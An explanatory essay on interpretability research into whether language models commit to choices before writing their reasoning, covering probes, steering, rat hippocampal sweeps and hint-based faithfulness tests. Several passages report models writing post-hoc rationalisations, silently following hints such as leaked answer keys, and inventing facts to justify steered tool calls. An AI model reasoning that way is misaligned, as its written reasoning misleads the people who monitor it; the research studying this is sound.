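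The random deletions matter because any large deletion can hurt a model. Removing the 45 parts of speech took out 585 directions, and removing 585 random directions lowered accuracy by almost 38 percentage points. To check whether they had removed more than the intended property, Elazar and colleagues gave that property back to the model explicitly and retrained the final step. This fully restored performance for the 12 parts of speech. For grammatical relations between words, it restored accuracy only to 73.8%, which means that deletion had also destroyed other information.

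These results apply only to the layer where the researchers intervened. They note that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries in earlier layers. In the main test, the input also included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

### Searching for the unchosen branch

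Sion tested whether a model's activations contain the path it decides against. Each problem, or "world", is a small graph described in text. Two actions, A and B, lead through a series of named states to rewards, and the model must answer with the letter of the better action. In a simplified example, A leads to K, then M, then a reward of 9, while B leads to R, then T, then a reward of 3. The model answers A, and a probe must then identify T, the second state on the path not taken, from the model's activations.

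A failed probe would mean little if the model couldn't do the task. Sion dropped three models that scored between 55% and 61% on easy worlds, which is close to guessing. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, got all 60 easy worlds right and 48 of 60 harder ones.

The probe's original target was the last state on the unchosen branch. Before recording any activations, Sion checked 300 trial worlds and found that this state always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A probe could have identified it from the smallest number, without following a path. Sion therefore switched the target to the second state, which the probe had to pick from six candidates.

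Sion preregistered the main test, fixing the probe, the comparisons and the criterion for success before seeing the test data. Each test item was a pair of related worlds, and the probe had to be right in both. Independent guesses would succeed on 1/6 × 1/6 of pairs, or 0.028. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, scored 0.195. A probe score of 0.10 would therefore have been well above chance but still below this baseline.

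Sion then looked for the reason and found that the probe couldn't even identify the state printed next to the chosen action. It worked by comparing the activation just before the answer with a vector for each candidate:

score(candidate) = (activation before the answer) · M · (vector for the candidate)

M is a matrix that the probe learns. The candidate vectors were those the model looks up before its first layer, which contain no information about the candidate's role in the graph. Simple probes, by contrast, could detect the model's choice almost perfectly and predict the difference between the two branches' rewards with a score of about 0.93. So the activations contained information relevant to the decision, but the probe with M was poorly suited to matching that information with arbitrary names.

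Replacing those vectors with activations from the places where the model had read each name greatly improved the probe's results. In the best version, the probe found the unchosen state in both worlds of a pair 69% of the time. But each world had only two second-level states, one on each branch, and a control that identified the chosen state and named the other succeeded in 82% of pairs. The probe's success could therefore have come entirely from information about the path the model took.

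### Pairs that rule out elimination

Sion redesigned the worlds because more data would not have solved this problem. In the new version, R on the unchosen branch leads to both T and V. In one world, T continues to the reward and V to a dead end, and in its partner the roles are reversed. The model's choice, the chosen path and the list of names are the same in both worlds. The probe has to identify whether T or V leads to the reward.

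Sion also placed the relevant mentions of T and V before the lines that differ. The activations at those mentions must therefore be identical in both worlds, and a check of 1,000 pairs confirmed that they were.

A probe that uses only the choice, the list of names and those activations can't be right more than half the time. Its input is the same in both worlds, so a deterministic probe gives the same answer in both. The correct answer is T in one world and V in the other, so the probe is right in at most one. A randomized probe does no better on average. If it outputs T with probability q and V otherwise, it is right with probability q in one world and 1 − q in the other, and the average is (q + 1 − q) / 2 = 0.5.

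To beat 0.5 reliably, the probe needs information from the activation just before the answer, which the model computes after reading the lines that differ. Such a result would not show whether the model followed the path forwards, worked backwards from the reward, or recorded the difference without using it to choose.

Sion also had to correct the statistics. The original plan was to compare the share of pairs in which the probe was right both times with 0.25, which is the chance rate only if the two guesses are independent. A probe that always gives opposite answers in the two worlds, but assigns them at random, is right in both worlds half the time and wrong in both the other half, so it scores 0.50. In simulations, the original test gave a false positive for such a probe every time. The corrected test scores each world separately against 0.5. It then randomly flips the sign of each group's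 deviation from 0.5 many times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as high as the real one.

Two positive controls tested whether the new probe was sensitive enough. In the first run, the probe identified the first state on the chosen branch 40% of the time, below the required 80%, so Sion treated the result for the unchosen branch as inconclusive. With more training data, the probe passed both controls.

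| What the probe had to find | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| First state on the chosen branch | 0.886 | 0.083 |
| Which state continues the chosen branch | 0.756 | 0.5 |
| Which state continues the unchosen branch | 0.521 | 0.5 |

A probe with no information about the unchosen branch would match or beat the last result about 18% of the time (p = 0.18), so the result isn't clear evidence that the probe had that information.

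### Why the option may still have been there

The probe result does not rule out that Gemma represented the unchosen branch. The probe examined one layer at one position and could detect only a simple kind of relationship. The controls show that the probe works for the chosen branch, but the model may store the other branch in a different form. The effect could also be real but small. The interval around 0.521 runs from 0.480 to 0.557, and Sion estimated that a new test with 600 groups of worlds would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

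Accuracy rose to 0.703 when the lines that differed came before the relevant mentions of T and V. In that order, the activations at the names can reflect which state leads to the reward, so the 0.5 limit no longer applies. A decoder that used only those activations scored 0.445, which suggests that the probe needed them in combination with the activation before the answer. Sion made this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs an independent test, but it shows that what a probe finds can depend on where the facts appear in the text.

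The model also might not need the target to choose between A and B. It only has to know roughly how large the reward is on each branch. The swap changes whether T or V leads to the reward, but apparently not the size of the reward. A model could compare 9 with 3 correctly without recording the state in between, just as the engineer could compare the risks of two dates without remembering every step of each migration. The difference in rewards, which simple probes could detect in the earlier worlds, is closer to what a comparison requires, but detecting it is still weak evidence of weighing because the rewards are printed in the prompt.

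The result also fits the possibility, raised earlier by the decoy-path experiment, that models barely develop the options they reject, since the chosen branch was easier to detect. But the comparison between branches is uneven, because Sion strictly controlled the order of the text only for the unchosen branch.

### Rats at a junction

The idea for the study came from recordings of rats. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, which are each most active when the animal is in a particular spot. Researchers can record many of these cells together and estimate the location their activity represents. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, did this as rats reached a decision point in a maze. The estimated location moved ahead of the animal, first down one path and then down the other.

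This looks like an animal considering its options in turn, especially since rats often pause at such points and turn their heads from side to side. But we can't expect the same in a transformer. The rat's activity unfolds over time, while Sion's probe examined a single position. A network's layers are successive stages of processing, not moments at which it imagines one path after another. The prompt also describes the whole graph, so a model can have information about both branches without exploring either.

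Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the sweeps in rats are deliberation. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, raised the possibility that the brain samples the space around an animal by a mechanism that doesn't depend on experience. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, simulated such a mechanism. In their model, a signal from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex alternated between 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right of the rat's heading, regardless of the maze's shape. The decoder could choose only locations inside the maze, so these straight sweeps looked like trips down the left and right arms. The limited set of possible answers helped to produce this result, as it did in Sion's elimination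 problem.

Nakano and colleagues then analysed existing recordings from one rat. The alternation also occurred on return trips, when the correct turn was always the same, and at a corner with only one way to go. Matching activity in the entorhinal cortex came about 35 milliseconds earlier at the decision point. They also note that in an earlier study, sweeps toward the two arms did not predict which way the animal went.

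Other evidence suggests that the content of sweeps matters. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* reports that when rats waited on a platform before choosing the next one, their sweeps pointed more consistently toward the goal before correct choices than before incorrect ones. This is a correlation, but Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) intervened in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* and found that damage to the hippocampus made rats less accurate in a task where the location of the reward changed. The damage affected everything the hippocampus does, so the experiment can't show that a sweep down the left arm helped a rat decide to go right.

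### Changing one option's consequences

To test causal guidance in a model, an experimenter would need to alter what the activations represent about one option's consequences and predict how the choice should change. Sion proposed such an intervention but didn't carry it out. Swapping "repeat" and "switch" in Claude, as described earlier, changed its choice, but the swaps altered the decision itself and didn't show how the model had reached it.

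Changing only one thing is hard. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own experiment, which changed the option that an expert opinion in the prompt supported. Because the answer the model had to explain stayed the same, this also changed whether the expert agreed with that answer. Similarly, if we copied activations from a world where B is the better action, we might transfer the model's conclusion that B is better along with its representation of B's reward.

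Sion's worlds suggest a way around this. In the invented example below, the model should choose A in both original worlds, but it should choose B if we move only B's reward from one world to the other.

| | Reward for A | Reward for B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| World the activations come from | 10 | 8 | A |
| World that receives them | 6 | 4 | A |
| Receiving world with B's reward replaced | 6 | 8 | B |

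A switch to B would suggest that the network compares B's new reward with A's after the point of the intervention. If the copied activations contained only the decision "choose A", or only the information that B's reward is 2 less than A's, the model would still choose A. The copied activations might also make the letter B more likely regardless of the rewards, so the experimenter should repeat the test in a world where A's reward is 12. If the model is comparing rewards, it should stay with A there.

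Removing information is a useful further test, but it has to be thorough. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that deleting a single direction does not test whether a model needs the information. Other directions may carry it too, which is why Elazar and colleagues kept training new probes until none succeeded.

A failed intervention would be hard to interpret. The rewards are still in the prompt, so later layers might retrieve the original value. The model might also have already computed its decision and stored it in later tokens, as in Li's experiment on cancelled orders.

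For the engineer's question, the experimenter would leave the message unchanged and replace the activations that represent the risk of losing data tonight with those from a message in which the backup succeeded. The recommendation should then shift toward tonight. The same replacement should make little difference if the message says the database is a disposable test copy, because losing its data wouldn't matter. If the recommendation still shifted just as much, the intervention would probably have made the word "tonight" more likely without changing how the model assessed the risk.

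## Choices that can be read before the reasoning is written

If the network favors Saturday before the assistant writes the first word of its trace, a paragraph about tonight may come too late to affect the choice. The model would be writing post-hoc reasoning for a choice it had already largely fixed. In 2026 several groups looked for this kind of early commitment with probes, forced answers and steering. Their results differ sharply from task to task, and some are weaker evidence of commitment than they first appear.

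### Tool calls

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how a model given a request and a list of software tools chooses between calling a tool and replying without one. In one case, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available sets the volume. The researchers tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B (about 4 and 9 billion parameters), on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. They recorded activations just before the first token of the reasoning trace, at several points along it and at its end. At each position, they trained a linear probe to predict whether the model would call a tool.

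They scored the probes with AUROC, often shortened to AUC, which measures how well a probe ranks cases. For the engineer's question it would be:

AUROC = P(a random run ending in "tonight" gets a higher score than a random run ending in "Saturday")

Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two runs that end in "tonight", and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that end in "Saturday". Of the four pairs with one run of each kind, only 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A probe that always predicts the more common choice also gets 0.5, because it gives every run the same score.

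Before the first token of the trace, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the trace, then climbed to nearly 1 by the end. The probes' reading before the trace matched their reading at its end in more than 80% of cases.

The two readings therefore differed in up to one case in five, either because the early probe was wrong or because the model changed course while writing. Some agreement would also occur by chance. About 57% of the When2Call examples require a tool, and two unrelated readings that each predicted a call at that rate would agree in 51% of cases (0.57² + 0.43²).

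Much of the decision may also be predictable from the prompt alone, since a model given a weather question and a weather tool will usually call the tool. The study's main results don't include a text-only baseline, so we can't tell how much better the activations predict the decision than the text does.

### Yes/no questions

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes/no question. The models can follow instructions and write short reasoning traces, but they were not trained to reason at length, unlike DeepSeek-R1. The models had to spot anachronisms (such as a soldier talking into an iPhone at Iwo Jima), judge whether an action is socially acceptable, judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and work out the order of three objects from clues. Each prompt ended in "Let's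 think step by step:", and the probe read the activations at the colon.

To test whether the models needed their traces, the researchers took 50 questions that each model had answered correctly on each task. They replaced the trace with dots, or with a version that GPT-5 had lightly edited to imply the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | AUC before the trace | Answers changed, trace removed | Answers changed, misleading trace |
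|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports sentences | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally helped most. It raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% there, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. This makes sense if a model can recognise an iPhone in the wrong period in a single pass but has to combine clues about order one after another.

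The anachronism results show that a model's answer can be predictable before it reasons and still change. The models rarely needed their traces, and the probes predicted the answers almost perfectly, yet a misleading trace changed more than half of the answers in every model. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form these answers early but hold them "defeasibly", so that contrary reasoning can still overturn them. On the social questions, the probes did equally well, but a misleading trace changed far fewer answers. The probes' AUC therefore didn't indicate how easily a misleading trace would change a model's answer.

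A low AUC is also hard to interpret, because a choice that a probe can't read before the trace doesn't necessarily depend on the trace. On logical deduction, the probe for Qwen 2.5 3B scored only 0.690, but all 50 of the model's answers stayed the same when the researchers removed the trace. The model may have computed the order during the few passes over the dots and the words that introduced the answer, or it may have stored it at the colon in a form that the probe couldn't detect.

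### Easy questions and hard ones

Much larger models show a similar difference between tasks. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, which has about 120 billion, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

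The researchers predicted the model's final answer from each part of the trace in three ways. A probe read the activations up to that point, a forced-answer prompt made the model choose immediately, and a second language model, the monitor, read only the text. The monitor could decline to name an answer if the text hadn't indicated one. The researchers called the reasoning performative when the probe could predict the answer well before the monitor could.

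On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor matched their accuracy only later. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in one option was above 90% before the trace began, and it didn't change while DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

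On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. To compare the two sets, Boppana and colleagues measured how much the change in accuracy over the trace differed between the probe and the monitor. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on recall and 0.012 on science. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker.

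Difficulty also depends on the model. The researchers repeated the recall test on smaller models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) that DeepSeek-AI had trained on R1's outputs. The largest model's answers were readable earliest. In the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. But results for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were similar to one another. An early readable answer is therefore partly a sign that the question is easy for the model.

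If the engineer's message says that the last backup failed and tonight's migration can't be undone, most models could probably choose Saturday immediately. We should expect the decision to come later if the message describes six dependent systems and the model has to work out the risk from how they are connected.

Much of the text that DeepSeek-R1 wrote after the probe became confident did little for accuracy, even on hard questions. When the researchers stopped the model as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on recall questions and saved 68% of the tokens. On the harder science questions, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half of the tokens.

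### What "wait" indicates

Boppana and colleagues also had a language model label the moments in DeepSeek-R1's recall traces where R1 seemed to reconsider, have a sudden realisation or backtrack. They then separated the 215 of 522 traces in which the probe was at least 90% confident in the final answer throughout.

The confident traces contained one such moment in every 50 steps, and the others one in every 22. That difference of roughly two to one is much weaker than the researchers' claim that the moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's confidence shifts. Harder questions could also lower confidence and increase reconsideration without the word "wait" marking any change in the model's leading answer.

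The timing is inconclusive. On recall questions, but not on science questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence as in other stretches. In GPT-OSS, the written reconsiderations tended to come before the jumps, and the results changed considerably when the researchers varied the length of the window. A line such as "Wait, what about tonight?" is mild evidence that the model wasn't certain while working on the question, but it doesn't show that the balance between the two dates shifted at that point.

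### When the answer stops changing

Researchers can also make a model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and record when the answer last changes. If the answers run C, C, B, C, D, D, D, the last change is from C to D, and the text after it did not alter the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. It also used a smoothed version that ignores changes lasting only a sentence or two, such as the switch to B. These brief switches occurred about three times per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions.

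For the smallest model, the answer changed in only 32% of cases, averaged over all tasks. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. In about half of the multiple-choice questions, the answer never changed. When the task was to select one tool from a list, it almost never changed, which fits the early readings that Esakkiraja and colleagues obtained for tool calls.

However, we can identify the last change only once the trace is finished. Like the driver who checks her mirror and sees an empty lane, a model might use the following 760 tokens to check its work, find no mistake and keep its answer.

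*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model can already give the correct answer at each point in a written arithmetic calculation (availability), and whether the answer then remains correct at every later point tested (observed commitment). A correct answer when the model is forced to respond at one point establishes only availability. Observed commitment applies only to the particular trace tested, because another continuation from the same point might have ended differently.

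### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues, in work led from the University of Groningen and published in June 2026, looked for the sentence at which an answer takes hold. They studied gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, with roughly 20, 14 and 26 billion parameters, on mathematics, logic and science questions. After each sentence i, they forced an answer and recorded p_i, the probability of the most likely answer token. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

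boundary = the i for which p_i − p_(i−1) is greatest

Every trace has a largest rise, so the definition alone doesn't imply a sudden decision. But in gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence was mostly close to either its starting level or its final one, and it stayed high after the boundary.

The boundary's position varied mainly between models. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty, which seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*. But they discarded every question that a model answered correctly without a trace. These were the easiest questions, where Boppana and colleagues found most of the early answers, so discarding them may explain much of the disagreement.

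Before the boundary, the models often gave a different answer, with an average confidence of about 0.69 in gpt-oss-20b. The researchers call these answers mid-guesses. On one set of mathematics problems, traces with mid-guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Separate traces for the same problem usually produced many of the same mid-guesses. These findings are good evidence that the models had not committed to their final answers at the start. If our assistant would have recommended tonight when interrupted halfway, but recommended Saturday at the end, something in the later passes changed its choice.

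The researchers also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 problems to see which part of the reasoning mattered more.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, numbers before the boundary altered | Answer unchanged, numbers after the boundary altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Alterations before the boundary did far more damage. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers also cut off the rest of the trace in that condition, so the model had no chance to correct the errors later. The right-hand column shows that the later text can also matter, since altering half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers, perhaps because the model copied a wrong result from near the end. The boundary marks where the original text stopped affecting the answer much, but different text after that point could still affect it.

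Scalena and colleagues also trained a probe on mathematics to tell mid-guesses from final answers, and it worked on logic and science questions too. For gpt-oss-20b, it recognised a final answer within two sentences of the boundary in 92% of the mathematics traces. For Gemma 4, the figure was only 62% on mathematics but 98–99% on the other sets. The activations thus carry some information about whether the current answer will last.

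The researchers point out that forcing a model to answer may make it choose when it would otherwise have kept deliberating. They also doubt that every kind of task has a commitment boundary. For example, a model that manages a migration over several hours makes many decisions, and may not have the single final answer that this method requires.

### A decision that appeared at the end

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) obtained almost the opposite result from the tool-call study. Their model, Qwen3-8B, read part of a group conversation and decided whether to contribute or stay silent. For example, it might correct a deadline that everyone else had accepted. Like tool calling, this is a decision about whether to act, and Qwen3-8B is from the same family as Qwen3-4B, with about twice as many parameters.

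Before the reasoning trace began, a probe on the model's activations predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier given only the text scored 0.631, so the activations added little. When the researchers probed a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the trace, the AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68. At the end of the trace, it was 0.976.

A comparison with a second version of the model, trained to give its decision directly without a trace, makes the early result more convincing. A linear probe at the same position in the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.997 on this version, while the text-only classifier scored 0.621. The probe could therefore detect a decision there when the model had already made one.

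The original model also seems to have relied on its trace. When it had to decide without a trace, it spoke in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with a trace. But with a trace, it missed more than half of the moments when it should have spoken.

From the activations before the trace, a probe could identify which of five kinds of contribution the conversation called for, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept, with a balanced accuracy of 0.506, where chance is 0.20. By the end of the trace, accuracy had fallen to 0.335. Mendi and Bent suggest that the model first registers what kind of situation it faces and then uses the trace to decide what to do. Similarly, our assistant's early activations might encode that the backup failed and that the database is important, but not a recommendation.

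The exact moment of decision remains uncertain. By the end of the trace, the model may already have written that it should stay silent, and the probe could be detecting those words. The flat readings in the middle of the trace may also underestimate what the network had computed. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes reading one token at a time performed near chance within long traces, while their own probe, which combined information from many tokens, succeeded. The probes in *Why2Speak* read one token at a time, as did those of Esakkiraja and colleagues, whose early dip may also result from this limitation.

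The study is also small. Its analysis along the trace used 196 examples, which the researchers had shortened to three lines of conversation each. With full conversations, they found a modest early signal beyond what the text revealed, and they describe the weak early reading as specific to the shorter format.

However, one of their behavioural tests is some evidence that the trace affects the decision. They compared traces cut in half with traces in which neutral filler replaced the missing reasoning. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions closer to those the model made with the full trace, by a modest but statistically reliable amount.

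Difficulty may explain why two similar decisions gave such different results. In the tool-call study, the request and the list of tools often make the right action fairly obvious. Whether to interrupt a conversation is a subtler judgment, and Qwen3-8B was not very good at it. This fits the pattern in the other studies, where choices were readable early mainly when the model could have made them without a reasoning trace. But the studies also used different prompts, controls and probe methods, so we can't attribute the whole difference to difficulty.

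### Why prediction is not commitment

A probe can predict a model's choice even if the model has not started working it out. The activations before the trace depend only on the prompt and the model's weights, so anything in the prompt that reliably leads to a certain choice can help the probe predict it. Similarly, a teacher who knows her pupils and the problem can often predict which of them will solve it before any of them has started.

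Suppose our assistant always works through the risks in writing and always recommends Saturday when the backup has failed. A probe that detects the failed backup would predict "Saturday" perfectly before the trace begins, but all the weighing may still happen in the trace. To show commitment, an experimenter would need evidence that the network has already settled on Saturday and would still recommend it if the written reasoning favored a different answer.

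A high AUROC shows that the prompt largely determines the outcome. If the same message led to "Saturday" in 60 of 100 runs and "tonight" in the other 40, the activations before the trace would be identical in every run, so no probe could be right about more than 60 of them. When a probe predicts nearly every choice correctly, random differences between traces evidently have little effect on the result. That is compatible with a fixed early choice and with reasoning that reliably leads to the same conclusion.

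The probe's confidence partway through a trace can also be misleading, because the model may not have settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a short piece of Python code. After the model had discussed each option, the probe was 90% confident in an answer that would have been right in an older version of Python. The model then noted that the question specified Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed.

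Even if the model really does commit to a choice before writing its reasoning, that doesn't show how it chose, because it could have compared the options while processing the prompt.

### Where the steering acted

Esakkiraja et al. and Cox et al. also steered their models. Esakkiraja et al. took the average activation before the trace in runs that ended in a tool call, subtracted the average for runs that didn't, and used the resulting vector to push the model towards or away from a call.

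At the strongest setting, steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the set of requests and the direction. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true/false task changed none. In the "Baby Shark" example, Qwen3-4B without steering answered that it had no tool for playing music. Under steering, its reasoning still mentioned the missing tool but led to setting the volume to 100.

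Two language models judged how the steered traces differed from the originals. When steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call, the judges agreed on the category in 58 cases. In 53 of these, they found that the model had invented facts, default values or intentions to justify the call. When steering stopped the same model from calling a tool, the judges agreed in 27 cases, 18 of which mainly showed longer hesitation. In one, long deliberation over whether "Pleasanton" needed a state name led the model to ask the user for more details instead of searching for a salon.

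These results don't show that the model's state before the trace determined the choice, because both teams steered the model while it wrote the trace. Esakkiraja and colleagues added their vector during both prompt processing and generation. Cox and colleagues added theirs only after the prompt, at every new token including the answer, so they never altered the position where their probe had found the answer. The steering could have pushed the model towards a different conclusion sentence by sentence.

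The tool-call study contains some evidence that it did. The researchers also steered Qwen3-4B with its reasoning switched off. These are the shares of decisions that changed at the strongest setting:

| Direction and request set | With a trace | Without a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Towards a tool call, When2Call | 62% | 29% |
| Away from a tool call, When2Call | 49% | 18% |
| Towards a tool call, BFCL | 53% | 27% |
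| Away from a tool call, BFCL | 26% | 20% |

In three of the four comparisons, steering was about twice as effective or more when the model wrote a trace. The trace should have made little difference if steering had simply replaced one fixed choice with another before the trace began. Each steered sentence becomes input for the next, which may strengthen the effect. But steering also acts on many more tokens when there is a trace, so the table doesn't isolate the influence of the written words.

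Cox and colleagues argue that at least some of the steering affected the answer without going through the written reasoning. In one example, Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest." The written reasoning supported the original answer, so it can't explain the new one. But they also steered the answer tokens, which could have pushed the model directly towards "no". They acknowledge this and take no position on whether steering changed an earlier commitment.

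Their judge also found that many traces were incoherent. In a random sample of 200 traces with changed answers, it classified 108 as making false statements and drawing a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Another 47 used false statements to support the new answer, as when a model claimed that Lionel Messi was a basketball player, and 40 drew the wrong conclusion from true statements. Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering along random directions, but the model seems to defend its answer with a coherent argument in only 47 of the sampled traces. And since the researchers imposed the new answers, even those cases don't show how often models rationalise without steering.

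Training models to reason may reduce the effect. When Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason before answering, the probes did clearly worse on three of the four tasks, though their AUC on anachronisms was still above 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect on all four. The researchers suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues could accurately predict the same model's tool calls before it wrote its reasoning, so some of its decisions can still be read early.

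These results are hard to extend to newer models. The larger models' answers in *Reasoning Theater* tended to be readable earlier, but GPT-OSS 20B was harder to steer than the models without reasoning training. Frontier models of late 2026 have probably had more reasoning training, and more questions are probably easy for them. The newest model in these studies is Gemma 4, and Scalena and colleagues note that their method can't probe closed frontier models because it needs access to activations.

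An experimenter could isolate the early state by steering only at the last position before the trace. For the engineer's question, they would add a vector for "tonight" there, then let the model write its trace and recommendation without further steering. If the model now recommends tonight instead of Saturday, the early state affected the choice, but perhaps only by changing what the model wrote. To find out, the experimenter could place the new trace after the original message, without steering, and have the model answer again. If it still recommends tonight, the written reasoning is enough to produce the change. If it recommends Saturday, the change depended on activations from before the trace, which the model could still attend to when it answered.

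## Why "genuine or rationalized" is more than one question

Suppose an experimenter finds that the assistant would have recommended Saturday before it wrote anything about tonight. Its written reasoning came too late to produce the recommendation, so that reasoning could be called rationalized. Suppose the experimenter then changes the message to say that the last backup succeeded, and the assistant switches to tonight, even when it has to answer immediately. The recommendation itself now looks like the result of genuine weighing.

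"Genuine" can mean that the model had not settled on a choice when it began to write, that the writing affected the choice, that the choice depended on the merits of the options, or that the choice depended on the reasons given in the text. One of these can be true without another, and several common arguments about AI reasoning rest on the mistake of inferring one from another.

### Choices made before the trace

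Even if a probe or a forced answer reveals the model's choice before the trace begins, the model may have weighed the alternatives while processing the prompt.

Cox and colleagues also measured their five models' accuracy when told to answer without reasoning. On questions about whether an action is socially acceptable, the models scored between 78.6% and 89.8%, where guessing would score about 50%. Four of the five did slightly better on these questions without written reasoning than with it. On logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most, the models scored between 62.4% and 78.4% without it. Writing out its reasoning lowered Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy on anachronisms from 77.6% to 67.2%.

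An answer the model forms before writing out its reasoning can depend on the content of the question, and is sometimes better than the one it gives afterward. This doesn't prove that the network compared options, since a learned rule could produce many of the same answers. But an early answer isn't evidence that the network didn't compare them.

Cox and colleagues also give a reason to expect a model that works well to choose its answer early. If the model is already confident and computation is limited, deriving the answer again is inefficient. If it makes a mistake halfway through the trace, it may do better to keep its first answer than to follow the mistake.

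Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe something similar. A model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16 when it is 13, then uses 13 to add up the sides. They count this as unfaithful, which is fair because the written steps lead to a different total, but the computation missing from the text was correct.

### What models leave out

A model may also have considered an option that its trace never mentions. Most of the evidence on omissions comes from experiments in which the experimenter puts a hint in the prompt, checks that the answer changed to match it, and looks for the hint in the trace.

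In an influential early study from 2023, as Barez and colleagues describe it, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but the models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Their main result, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), was that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

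Young then tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace depended on the hint. A second method searched each trace for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and passed the remaining traces to three other models. The table covers the 10,276 runs in which the model changed its answer to the hinted one.

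| Hint | Runs | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorized access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

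By Sonnet's judgement, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these runs, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the criterion was broader and that the model may have been updated between the two studies.

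The lowest figure in the table may also be too low. A sixth hint consisted only of moving the wrong answer to the first position, and 186 answers changed to match it. If ordinary variation between runs produced a similar number of matches for the other hints, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 runs in the first row. We shouldn't expect the traces from those runs to mention the hint, since it would have had no effect on the answer.

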